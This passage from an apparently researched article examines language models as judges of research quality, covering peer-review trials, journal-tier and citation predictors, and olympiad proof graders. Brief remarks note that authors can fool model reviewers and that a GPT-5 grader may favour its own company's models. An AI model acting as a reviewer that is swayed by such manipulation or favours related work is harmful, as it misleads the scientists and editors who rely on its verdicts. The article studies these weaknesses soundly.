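| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models scored accepted papers significantly higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished oral papers from posters. Similarly, in the poetry experiment, Claude distinguished amateur poems from published ones much more easily than it distinguished between poems published in the two kinds of magazine.

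The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human figure averages several reviewers, which allows finer distinctions, while each model gave a single score. The conference also used the human ratings when choosing papers for talks, so those ratings were bound to match its choices fairly well. But if the models' scores contained much information about which papers were exceptional, the average scores of the two groups should have differed at least slightly, with 100 papers in each.

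Gemini's scores were also inflated. Its median score for rejected papers was as high as Claude's for oral papers, and it gave 16 rejected papers an 8. A conference could correct for uniformly inflated scores by raising its cutoff, but this wouldn't separate papers that a model scores the same.

Zhu and colleagues found a different kind of inflation when GPT-5-mini reviewed 1,441 papers from two older conferences. For each possible score, they gave the model one reference paper that had received that score from all its human reviewers. GPT-5-mini still overrated papers that human reviewers had scored low, but its scores for highly rated papers were closer to the reviewers' scores.

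Any judge would produce part of this pattern, because some of the lowest-rated papers had probably just drawn harsh reviewers. A new reviewer should likewise score the top papers a little lower, as GPT-5.4 and Claude did with the oral papers. GPT-5-mini scored the best papers fairly close to how humans did, so it was probably also lenient in general.

Model reviewers aren't consistently harsh or lenient, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the model and prompt behind it. Most of the models in Hamroun's study were severe, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini were generous. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's ratings depended heavily on the reviewing instructions.

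### Papers written by machines

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether model reviewers favour papers written by models. They took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write other papers from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then played three reviewers and a senior reviewer who summarised their opinions, while simulated authors replied to criticisms.

The machine-written papers won 66% of comparisons with human papers on the same keywords and lost 26%. The simulated conference accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human papers. The average scores were closer, at 6.21 and 5.94 out of 10, but the cutoff for acceptance was 6, so a small difference in scores changed many decisions.

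To save time, the system predicted the results of the experiments in the machine-written papers instead of running them. This makes the 78% acceptance rate look alarming, although human reviewers often can't detect invented results either. It also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because predicted results may be tidier than real ones, and the reviewer may have rewarded that tidiness instead of the writing.

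A second experiment separated style from content by having a model rephrase parts of human papers without changing what they said. For papers with an average score of 5.69, rephrasing 40% of the text raised the average to 5.94, a gain nearly as large as the original gap between human and machine papers. Some of the rephrased passages may have been clearer, which a reviewer could reasonably reward, but the research was the same. This is fairly good evidence that style alone can raise a borderline paper above the acceptance threshold.

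The human check is weaker evidence because Li and colleagues used only the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in score. In these pairs, the model reviewer gave the machine papers an average of 6.5 and the human papers 5.68, but people preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the machine paper in 33.3%. This suggests that the model reviewer was often wrong when it most strongly favoured machine papers, but it doesn't show which papers people would prefer in typical pairs.

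The model also tended to give low scores to human-written papers about risks, bias and limitations. A few still scored below the cutoff after five rounds of revision, including one that the real ICLR had accepted in 2024. With so few papers, this is only a reason to check newer models for the same bias.

Authors can also manipulate model reviewers, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

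### Agreement about novelty

Automated reviewers differ widely in how often they call work novel, so whether a paper looks original could depend on which system a conference chose. *PRISM* extracted the statements about novelty from human and automated reviews. Of the human statements, 62% called the work novel, compared with 83% of those from an automated reviewer called SEA and 41% of those from another, DeepReview.

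SEA nevertheless had the highest score for novelty assessment, 0.85 against 0.80 for people. This score measures how well retrieved papers support a reviewer's statements. Retrieval favours statements that a paper is novel over statements that it isn't, so SEA's tendency to agree with authors probably raised its score. The scores are also uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite assigned them, and its agreement with senior researchers had a kappa of only 0.33.

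*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on finance papers and found the same weakness with a different method. The model's scores for correctness and exposition helped predict which papers from two 2024 meetings would appear in the top three finance journals, but its scores for originality and significance did not improve the prediction. Giving it a guide with instructions to consider importance did not help. GPT-4o is an old model, and publication is a rough measure of originality, though editors at those journals presumably care a good deal about originality and significance.

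Part of the difference may come from what reviewers pay attention to. Zhu and colleagues found that human reviewers put more emphasis on novel study design and clear presentation, while GPT-5-mini focused on empirical rigour and technical implementation. The three newer models that reviewed ICLR papers criticised them more often than people did for lacking comparisons with existing methods. A model can check for a missing comparison by reading the paper, but judging novelty requires knowing what work already exists in the field and what researchers there would find interesting.

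### AI reviews at AAAI-26

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the conference received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people.

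Heng Li reports that, in a survey afterwards, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones. They named weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and excessive length as the main faults of the AI reviews. This fits the idea that models are better at criticising a paper than at judging its importance. Authors may prefer reviews that ask less of them, but that bias is unlikely to favour long lists of minor complaints.

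Those lists were also easy to tolerate at AAAI-26 because authors did not have to answer the AI reviews point by point. Journals normally require authors to reply to every comment, and Li says no study has tested how AI reviews affect that kind of review cycle. He once saw a model produce more than 30 bullet points on a paper he was reviewing.

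## Judges trained on publication and citation records

Off-the-shelf models seem better at criticising a paper than at judging how much it matters. Developers could try to teach them to judge importance using a field's records of where each paper was published and how often other researchers cited it. These records cover millions of papers and are easy to collect, whereas the judge trained on scientists' ratings of hypotheses needed thousands of volunteers. But where a paper is published and how often it is cited depend on much besides its quality, and a judge trained on these records may learn those other influences too.

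### Predicting the journal from the idea

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained small models to predict the prestige of the journal that published a research idea. In each of eight social sciences, experts sorted journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. Each article took its journal's tier.

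A language model then condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, covering the research question, the gap in earlier work, the approach and the claimed contribution. The pitch left out the results, the authors and the journal. In one example, the researchers ask how listing video gaming rather than volleyball on a CV affects an applicant's chances.

Each training example paired a pitch with its tier, and training raised the probability that the model gave to the right tier. Each field had about 2,100 to 5,600 examples. Training three models in all eight fields cost around $80 in fees and used 72 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor.

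The test articles all appeared after June 2025. A quarter came from each tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Field | Best trained judge | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5 | 33.5 |
| Economics | 69.5 | 44.5 |
| Communication | 67.5 | 31.5 |
| Sociology | 65.5 | 31.9 |
| Management | 59.2 | 38.8 |
| Political science | 58.5 | 35.0 |
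| Business and finance | 55.5 | 33.5 |
| Public administration | 55.0 | 30.0 |

In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Individual experts chose the right tier 36.2% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right for 41.6% of pitches. The majority vote of 174 junior researchers was right for 40.8%. Eleven leading off-the-shelf models averaged 31.1%.

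### Four tiers or two pitches

The off-the-shelf models look almost useless by this measure, but they were much more accurate when they only had to choose the better of two management pitches. The table shows percent accuracy on both tasks.

| Judge | Four tiers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trained | 55.0 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.0 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8 | 77.3 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 |

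Grok 4.1 Fast picked the idea from the better journal in 74.0% of pairs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 76.0% before any training. But the models used the four-tier scale badly. Six of the eleven never called a pitch "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. A judge that puts every pitch in one tier scores exactly 25%, even if it could have ranked them well.

A rough calculation shows how much the scale matters. Suppose a judge's impressions of the pitches in each tier follow a bell curve, and the curves are equally wide and evenly spaced. Half of the 300 test pairs came from neighbouring tiers, and we can assume the rest were spread evenly over the wider combinations. A judge that gets 74% to 79% of such pairs right would then put 42% to 46% of pitches in the right tier, if it drew the lines between tiers in the best places. For the trained GPT-4.1, the same calculation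 gives 53%, close to its actual 55.0%.

By this estimate, poorly placed cutoffs between ratings account for about three fifths of the gap between GPT-5.2 and the trained GPT-4.1, and about two fifths of the gap for Gemini. Training did improve GPT-4.1's ranking, raising its score on pairs by eight points, but much of what the model learned was where management scholars draw the line between a "fair" and a "strong" journal.

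The experts may have had the same problem. Their agreement on the exact tier was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa 0.047). Krippendorff's alpha, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.307. The experts seem to have roughly agreed on which ideas were better but set the boundaries between tiers differently, whereas the trained judge had been given 4,479 examples of where those boundaries fell.

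The majority vote is also a noisy measure of what experts know. Each pitch had only 3.2 expert ratings on average, and the 41.6% figure excludes the 31 of 120 pitches with tied votes. The judge's lead is probably real, but it doesn't show that a small model understands management research better than the field's editors do. A fairer test would give the experts the same pairs, or first show them some pitches with their tiers. Seeing labeled examples first helped non-experts match expert ratings of drawings.

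### Confidence, short pitches and older records

A judge that is more confident when it is right can be useful even if it is often wrong, because an editor can act on its confident verdicts and send the rest to people. The trained judges' confidence was the probability they gave to the tier they chose. In every field and for every model, it was higher on average for correct answers than for wrong ones. When Gong and colleagues kept only the most confident tenth of predictions, average accuracy was 94.6%, though in management that tenth is only 12 pitches. The experts' confidence did not reliably predict whether they were right.

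An editor still can't assume that the judges' probabilities are accurate. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a judge's confidence and its accuracy. It averaged 9 percentage points for the best-calibrated model, GPT-4.1-nano. Qwen3-4B had the highest accuracy in management, 59.2%, but its calibration error there was 36 points, the worst of all 24 combinations of model and field. This suggests that it was typically about 95% sure of its answer. GPT-5.5, without training, was even more overconfident, with an average error of 63 points.

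To test what the judges relied on, the researchers cut the management pitches to 40 to 60 words, which removed much of the theory and the claims about the contribution. The trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano had scored about the same on full pitches, at 55.0% and 57.5%, but on the shortened ones GPT-4.1 fell to 49.2% and GPT-4.1-nano to 33.3%. Apparently the smaller model had learned details of the longer format, while the larger one could predict the tier from little more than the research question.

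The judges also went out of date. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The model trained on older articles rated about 50% too many pitches "exceptional", which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards at the top journals. Part of the drop in score may have come from its smaller training set (3,368 examples instead of 4,479), but anyone using such a judge would still need to retrain it regularly.

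Written reasoning did not help. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before choosing a tier reached only 40.3%. The researchers suggest that this kind of judgement is easier to learn from examples than to put into words. But the comparison was uneven, because the reward for the reasoning models also gave partial credit for choosing a neighbouring tier. A model that could not tell the tiers apart would earn 0.40 on average by choosing a middle tier and 0.325 by choosing the top or bottom one, so the reward encouraged models to choose a middle tier when unsure.

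Long reasoning did not improve GPT-5.5's score across all eight fields, which was 31.2% with it and 32.3% without it. Both scores are so close to chance that they are weak evidence about judges that can use the scale properly.

### Clues in the topic

The 85.5% in psychology is suspiciously high for a task on which editors in management could barely agree. One possible reason is that several lower-tier psychology journals each cover a single subject, such as happiness or ageing in the "fair" tier, and religion or pregnancy and infancy in the "limited" tier. A judge could learn that pitches about religion usually belong in the bottom tier without learning to tell good research on religion from bad.

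The pattern is similar in economics. The lower tiers include specialist journals on farming, culture and health. When the best trained judge called an economics pitch "fair", it was right 97% of the time. But it correctly identified only 46% of the pitches from the top five journals, which publish on almost any topic.

Gong and colleagues argue against this explanation. They point out that untrained models have been exposed to a lot of text about which journals are prestigious, so they should have done better if superficial clues revealed the tier. But an untrained model has no information about which journals the researchers put in each tier.

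When the researchers named well-known journal rankings in a prompt, the models began matching pitches to journals by topic and style, so the researchers left that prompt out of their main comparison. Their trained judges could have learned the same matches from thousands of labels without seeing a journal's name.

The pitches also contain clues about execution. According to the article, the researchers removed the methods, but the gaming pitch mentions an experiment with four conditions, and another pitch mentions a three-wave survey of employees and their partners. A judge could learn that top journals prefer certain designs. A study's design may be a legitimate sign of quality, but a judge that relies on it isn't judging the idea alone.

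Training in one field carried over poorly to the others. Judges trained on management averaged only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields. A general ability to recognize good ideas should have carried over better. The judges may have learned mainly about journals, or good research may differ between fields. A more direct test would be to leave all articles from some journals out of the training data and see whether the judge could place them.

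### Predicting which paper gets more citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the influence of topic by comparing papers only within a subfield. From 2.1 million preprints, they built 720,341 pairs of papers from about the same date and labelled the more cited paper in each pair as better. That paper needed at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap had to be at least 30% of the higher count. About 83% of the pairs were in physics.

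The trained model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. Training uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model learned the task while writing out its reasoning, but the experiment has no version without reasoning for comparison.

The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers whose citation counts differed by at least 32, which made them easier to judge than many of the training pairs. A judge had to choose the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would be correct on 25% of pairs.

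| Judge | Main test (%) | Papers from 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 58.1 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 69.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81.6 | not tested |

Training helped both small models a great deal, but the better one beat GPT-5.4 by only 11 pairs in 1,000, a gap that could easily be luck. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%) and worse in mathematics and physics. A majority vote of three other off-the-shelf models reached 84.4%, though each seems to have judged each pair in only one order, which makes a correct answer easier. The results therefore don't support the idea that models need special training on a field's records to predict what that field will value.

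GPT-5.4's score may partly reflect training data about which of the older papers became famous. Using the papers from 2025 would have reduced this problem, but Tong and colleagues tested no frontier model on them. They did test their own judge on pairs from September to December 2025, after the release of the model they had trained to make it. Its accuracy on these pairs was 81.4%, up from 69.6% before training, so memorization of those papers can't explain the gain.

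Training also improved the judge's performance in new fields. After training only on computer science, the 30-billion-parameter model improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, the model trained on all fields improved from 65.0% to 70.6%.

The judge also became better at predicting which of two papers reviewers at the machine-learning conference ICLR had scored higher, with its accuracy rising from 76.8% to 88.5%. This is useful evidence because reviewers score a submission without knowing how many citations it will collect. But the pairs were very easy, because each matched a paper from the top of the ratings with one from the bottom, and half of the pairs differed by more than 6 points on a 10-point scale. The result shows that the judge can tell highly rated papers from poorly rated ones, which is much easier than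 ranking several good papers.

One of the judge's printed explanations suggests what it may have learned. Given two papers posted a week apart in July 2025, one on an algorithm for training language models and the other on generating training data, it correctly chose the algorithm paper. It explained that such algorithms last longer than methods for generating data, which change quickly. That is a sensible basis for forecasting citations, but it concerns the papers' topics rather than how well either team did its work.

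### Prizes, patents and a score for taste

*SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of items on seven kinds of impact: citations, awards, patents, media attention, and the popularity of a project's code, datasets and models. It contains 215,928 pairs from 19 fields. After training on all seven kinds, a 4-billion-parameter model chose the more successful item in 68.5% of pairs on average, up from 58.9% before training. The best off-the-shelf model tested, o4-mini, scored 64.2%. Each pair appeared in only one order, so random guessing would score 50%.

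On citations alone, the trained model scored 69.9%, barely ahead of o4-mini's 68.8%. Awards were the easiest, with the trained model at 83.7% and o4-mini at 77.2%. The researchers suggest that a small committee's preferences may be more consistent than the reactions of a whole field. They also warn that the models' training data probably included information about the winners.

That warning matters most for the Nobel Prize pairs, which match a prize-winning paper with another by the same scientist. If a model's training data included what the scientist won the prize for, the model could pick the winning paper without assessing either one. The trained models averaged 89.8% on these pairs and 74.8% on best-paper awards.

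Training on all seven kinds of impact together worked better than training on each one separately (68.5% against 63.2%). This could mean that good work tends to succeed in several ways, which would support treating these records as evidence of quality. It could also mean that the same fashionable topics attract citations, news coverage and downloads, or that the model benefited from more training data.

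In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of 300 papers a score from 0 to 100, which they describe as a measure of research taste. The papers cover physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. Citations count for 29.5% of the score, the journal's standing for 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team for 10.1%. The rest comes from computed measures of the paper's novelty, breadth and disruptiveness (how far it breaks with earlier literature).

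The total score is a poor reference standard for quality because it partly depends on who did the research. One physics paper from 1998 has a total of 46.36 and a team score of 13.77 out of 100. The same paper from a group with a top team score would have had a total 8.7 points higher. Every measure, including those for novelty, is weighted by how well it predicted citations and journal standing in quantum physics.

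Ten recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to estimate these scores. Without tools, they generally overrated the papers. Most models improved when they could look up citation counts, journals and authors, which is unsurprising because the scores are partly based on the same data. But GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse with the tools and severely underrated more than half of the papers.

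The models' estimates of novelty, conceptual innovation and disruptiveness had almost no correlation with the computed scores, whether or not the models had tools. The models may have failed to recognise originality, or the formulas may have failed to capture it. The measure of disruptiveness, for instance, depends on whether later papers cite the work without citing its predecessors, which nobody could tell from an abstract. We can't tell which explanation is right without expert ratings, which Gao and colleagues did not use but name as a next step.

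### What pooling can and can't remove

The best argument for training on these records is that they pool thousands of verdicts, so the luck in any one editorial decision matters much less. Success on new papers means that the judge has learned patterns that recur across many decisions, as with the judge trained on scientists' ratings. Some of these patterns probably reflect real standards that a single reviewer might not be able to state or apply consistently.

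But pooling verdicts can't remove a bias they share, just as pooling repeated runs of one language model can't remove that model's bias. If most reviewers in a field prefer a fashionable method, that preference has some effect on every journal decision, and a judge trained on those decisions learns it. Accurate predictions for later years don't rule out this bias, because fashions and prestige also last for years.

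Another weakness of citations is that they partly measure how many people work on a topic. A modest improvement to a popular tool can get hundreds of citations from its users, while a deep result in a small area may get twenty. Tong and colleagues therefore tested their judge on 245 pairs of papers on closely related topics and 541 pairs linked to the same computer scientist. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points. This is good evidence that the judge learned to recognize more than broad topics or famous authors, though two papers on similar topics can still differ in how many people will find them useful.

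### How unusual papers fare

If journals and readers undervalue unusual work, a judge trained on their decisions would be least reliable where originality matters most. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) provides the best-known evidence that they undervalue it. The study covered 1,056,936 research articles from 2001 and measured each article's novelty by whether its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to unlikely combinations.

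Highly novel papers were more likely to become top-cited in the long run, but less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years. They also tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor (the average number of recent citations per article) than expected. The publication and citation records used to train judges can therefore both make a novel paper look worse than it later turns out to be.

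More recent studies show that the effect depends on the kind of novelty. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) found no significant link between introducing a new topic and citations over five years, unless other researchers then took the topic up. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) examined 15,322 articles in *Nature Communications* and found that those with new results alone received more citations than those that also had new theory and new methods. However, a language model classified the novelty in that study, so some of the doubts about model judges also apply to its findings.

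Other evidence makes it hard to claim that journals simply punish originality. In 2022, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues studied submissions to 49 journals and found that more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted. *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (2019) found that highly novel grants were more likely to lead to work in prestigious journals.

*Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) recounts a finding that the papers with the highest impact tend to combine a few very unusual references with an otherwise conventional set. Reviewers and readers may welcome a new idea when most of the paper is familiar, but resist or overlook it when little is. This may help reconcile the evidence on trained judges, since a judge could learn to recognise this mixture and still underrate work that departs further from what its field knows.

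Delayed recognition is a particular problem for Scientific Judge's test on later papers. Tong and colleagues counted citations in July 2026 for papers from 2025, so the papers had been out for only about 7 to 19 months. Novel papers tend to have fewer citations than other papers at that stage. A judge with the same bias against novel papers would score higher on the test than one that correctly predicted which papers would matter in fifteen years.

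Researchers could measure the bias with existing data. They could train one judge on the first two years of citations to a set of older papers and another on the first fifteen. If the judge trained on early citations consistently ranked novel papers lower than the other judge did, the short window would be the cause. If both ranked them low, even though many had eventually been highly cited, the cause would more likely be how language models read unusual work.

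## Professional tasks and mathematical proofs

Showing that a judge undervalued a paper can take fifteen years of citations, but some expert work can be checked much faster. An accountant can recompute the totals in a spreadsheet, and a mathematician can go through a proof line by line. If model judges struggle mainly with originality and taste, they should do better on such work.

### Blind comparisons in 44 occupations

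*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The deliverables include spreadsheets, slide decks and design drawings, and an average task takes an expert seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a human expert. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

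OpenAI therefore trained a cheaper grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. It agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Each verdict could favor the model's work, favor the human's or be a tie. Two matching verdicts counted as 1 in the agreement rate, a tie and a preference as 0.5, and opposite preferences as 0.

The grader is further from the highest agreement it could reach than the five-point gap suggests. If we ignore ties and assume that each side wins about half the time, a perfect judge of the experts' shared view would agree with an individual expert about 78% of the time, roughly 13 points more than the grader did.

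The averages also include some easy comparisons. Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from an expert's and less likely to be preferred.

Agreement was lower when the grader, GPT-5, assessed work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference, but GPT-5 may also have misread some tasks the same way when grading them as when doing them. The same may be true of the judges that passed their own faulty code.

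Even with an unbiased grader, 220 tasks are too few to distinguish models of similar ability. When UK Government BEIS submitted work by GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, it scored 47.3%, plus or minus 6.2 points. OpenAI marks 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable, for example because the grader can't go online or run the necessary software.

The experts considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. GPT-5 was especially strong on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall results and did particularly well on appearance. A wrong total is easy to check, but you can't tell from a single overall preference whether the total or the layout decided it. The grader dates from 2025, and one built on a current model might well agree with experts more closely.

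### What a marking scheme gives a judge

Proofs leave less room for taste. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, graders score each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme that lists which partial results earn points. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) note that most solutions get either 5 to 7 points or 0 to 2, and that graders are usually quite consistent.

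A marking scheme defines what each score means. Several judges in earlier experiments ranked work fairly well but used the scoring scale badly, partly because they hadn't been given the standards experts use for each score. A judge often also gets a reference solution, which shows one valid argument, so it doesn't have to solve the problem before checking an attempt.

Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro both aids and had it grade proofs by 14 models. Its average score for each model correlated with the human experts' average at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But in a separate test without either aid, the best grader put only 54.0% of 1,000 individual proofs in the right one of four categories, compared with about 25% for guessing.

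The researchers point out that averaging explains much of this difference. Suppose a grader's random error on one proof has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Over 30 proofs, the error in the average shrinks to 2.5/√30, or about 0.46 points, which is 6.5% of full marks. The models' scores on the basic problems ranged from 12% to 89%, so errors of that size would barely change their ranking, but a student graded on one proof would still face the full 2.5-point error.

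Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, compared how models graded the same 48 proofs with and without a marking scheme and reference solution. They took correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them. Two experts' marks had a quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with the marking scheme and reference solution, and the best model without them reached 0.53.

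The aids raised kappa by only 0.06 on average. Some small models did worse with them, apparently because they couldn't follow the reference solution. Graders also differed in severity, as model reviewers of papers did. With the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro was about 1.4 points too generous and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 0.6 points too harsh.

A newer grader did much better on the simpler question of whether a proof solves the problem. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave each proof 5 to 7 points if it was complete apart from at most two minor defects, and 0 otherwise. A panel of IMO medallists agreed with it on whether the problem was solved for 48 of 50 proofs. With so few proofs, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%.

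This is compatible with the lower kappas, because two graders who give a proof 5 and 7 disagree on the mark but agree that it solves the problem. Even the experts in Ospanov and colleagues' study gave the same mark only 58% of the time. The errors planted in that study were also meant to be subtle. The 96% result is still good evidence that a strong current model can usually tell a complete olympiad proof from a failed one.

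### Errors that graders miss

Graders miss some errors that are simple once someone points them out. One proof in Luong and colleagues' study established that A is at least B and that A is at least C, then concluded that B is at least C. (Ten is at least three and at least seven, but three is not at least seven.) Their grader often missed this kind of mistake in an otherwise plausible argument. In *GTBench* (2026), which tested proofs about networks of points and lines, the model judge seemed to miss subtle errors in definitions.

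Repeated checks can all miss the same error. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system in which versions of Nvidia's Nemotron model both write and check proofs. Of 25 proofs that passed its checks in a development test, one relied on a symmetry that didn't exist, and its conclusion was false. Three versions of Nemotron had each judged that proof eight times and given it full marks all 24 times. A jury of models from three other companies gave it 0, so using judges with different training can help.

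Requiring more judgments to agree reduces such mistakes but also rejects many good proofs. The table shows the effect on 300 difficult proofs when two versions of Nemotron made eight judgments each, with the outside jury's verdict as the reference standard.

| Judgments needed to accept a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
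| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

Strictness suited the system's purpose because accepting a wrong proof ended the search for a correct one, while rejecting a correct proof usually only caused a delay. The same rule would fail most of the students who had solved the problem if a teacher used it to mark an exam.

At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points. The system's own checks and the outside jury of models both estimated about 32, because they overrated its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. The researchers call this a shared blind spot, and they may be right, but the error was two points in total. Some of it may also reflect different rules for partial credit, since neither set of model graders had the official marking scheme.

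Human experts also disagree about proofs, especially at research level. In *IMProofBench* (2025), graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether a solution reached the correct result, but only 66.7% of the time on whether it contained incorrect logic and 68.9% of the time on mathematical insight.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has about 30 expert referees assess AI proofs of research problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) covers 39 proofs by four systems, each reviewed by two or three referees who didn't know which system had written it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) excluded one weak system and kept only the proofs on which referees agreed, which left 16 of the other systems' 29 or 30 proofs. When referees disagree about a proof, a model grader that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

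### Answers that the scheme did not foresee

Whoever writes a marking scheme in advance has to guess how people will solve the problem. Suppose the problem is to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². A scheme might give 2 points for checking the case n = 1, and 5 for showing that if the claim holds for one number, it holds for the next.

One student instead draws a single dot and adds L-shaped borders of 3, 5 and 7 dots, then explains why each border turns a square into the next larger square. If the explanation is complete, the proof deserves full marks, but a judge that looks only for the listed steps may give it very few.

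A rule that any complete proof earns 7 points would fix that case, but it wouldn't help with an unfinished version of the dot argument, because nobody has decided how many points half of it should earn. The judge also has to verify the argument without help from the reference solution, and no model in Ospanov and colleagues' test exceeded 0.53 under that condition. Model graders are therefore probably least accurate on the most original proofs.

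Luong and colleagues' instructions to their grader show the same tension. They describe the reference solution as only one valid approach, but generally deny partial credit for progress that the guidelines don't list. In one case, a model's solution was entirely different from the expected one. Its main lemma was false as written because it omitted a condition, but adding that condition made the proof sound. A human grader gave it 6 out of 7, while the automatic grader marked it wrong. The error means this isn't purely a case of penalising originality, but the human grader could see how small the repair was.

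*When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that a model grader in a university course often identified real mistakes but penalized them more harshly than teaching assistants did. The grader also sometimes marked down solutions whose approach differed a lot from the instructor's.

For olympiad problems the damage is probably limited, since a marking scheme usually covers the one or two most common approaches and few solutions fall completely outside it. But some schemes are too narrow. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write marking schemes for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad from several reference solutions. Some excluded even minor variations on valid approaches, and the team had to revise most of them by hand. Small wording problems still misled the model judges and caused much of their disagreement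 with human graders.

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) points out that human graders mark some sample answers first, revise the marking scheme when unexpected answers appear, and compare borderline cases. A simple model grader marks each answer separately, so if five students use the same unforeseen method, it can repeat the same mistake on all five and has no way to detect the pattern.

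### Ten Erdős problems in October 2025

A correct proof may be neither new nor important. The clearest examples come from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand questions that vary widely in difficulty. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025.

Earlier that month Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found papers that already solved them. "Open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the announcement.

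In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke describe the results as published solutions that GPT-5 had located. Finding them was useful because answers to Erdős's questions are scattered across decades of papers, and mathematicians had lost track of some. The mistake was to treat a label on a website as evidence that the results were new.

Later models wrote their own proofs, but the results were not necessarily new. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), AI produced a proof for Erdős problem 397, which turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Problem 728 had been open, but it was minor and was solved with known methods.

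Mathematicians now record such differences on a public wiki. The table shows its main categories with approximate counts from mid-2026, as given in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics.

| Category | What it means | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | No significant human involvement, and no comparable result found in the literature | 60 |
| AI alongside literature | No significant human involvement, but someone later found a comparable result | 25 |
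| AI building on literature | No significant human involvement, and a comparable result was already known | 40 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant human involvement | 120 to 130 |
| Literature search | AI helped find earlier or related work | 80 |

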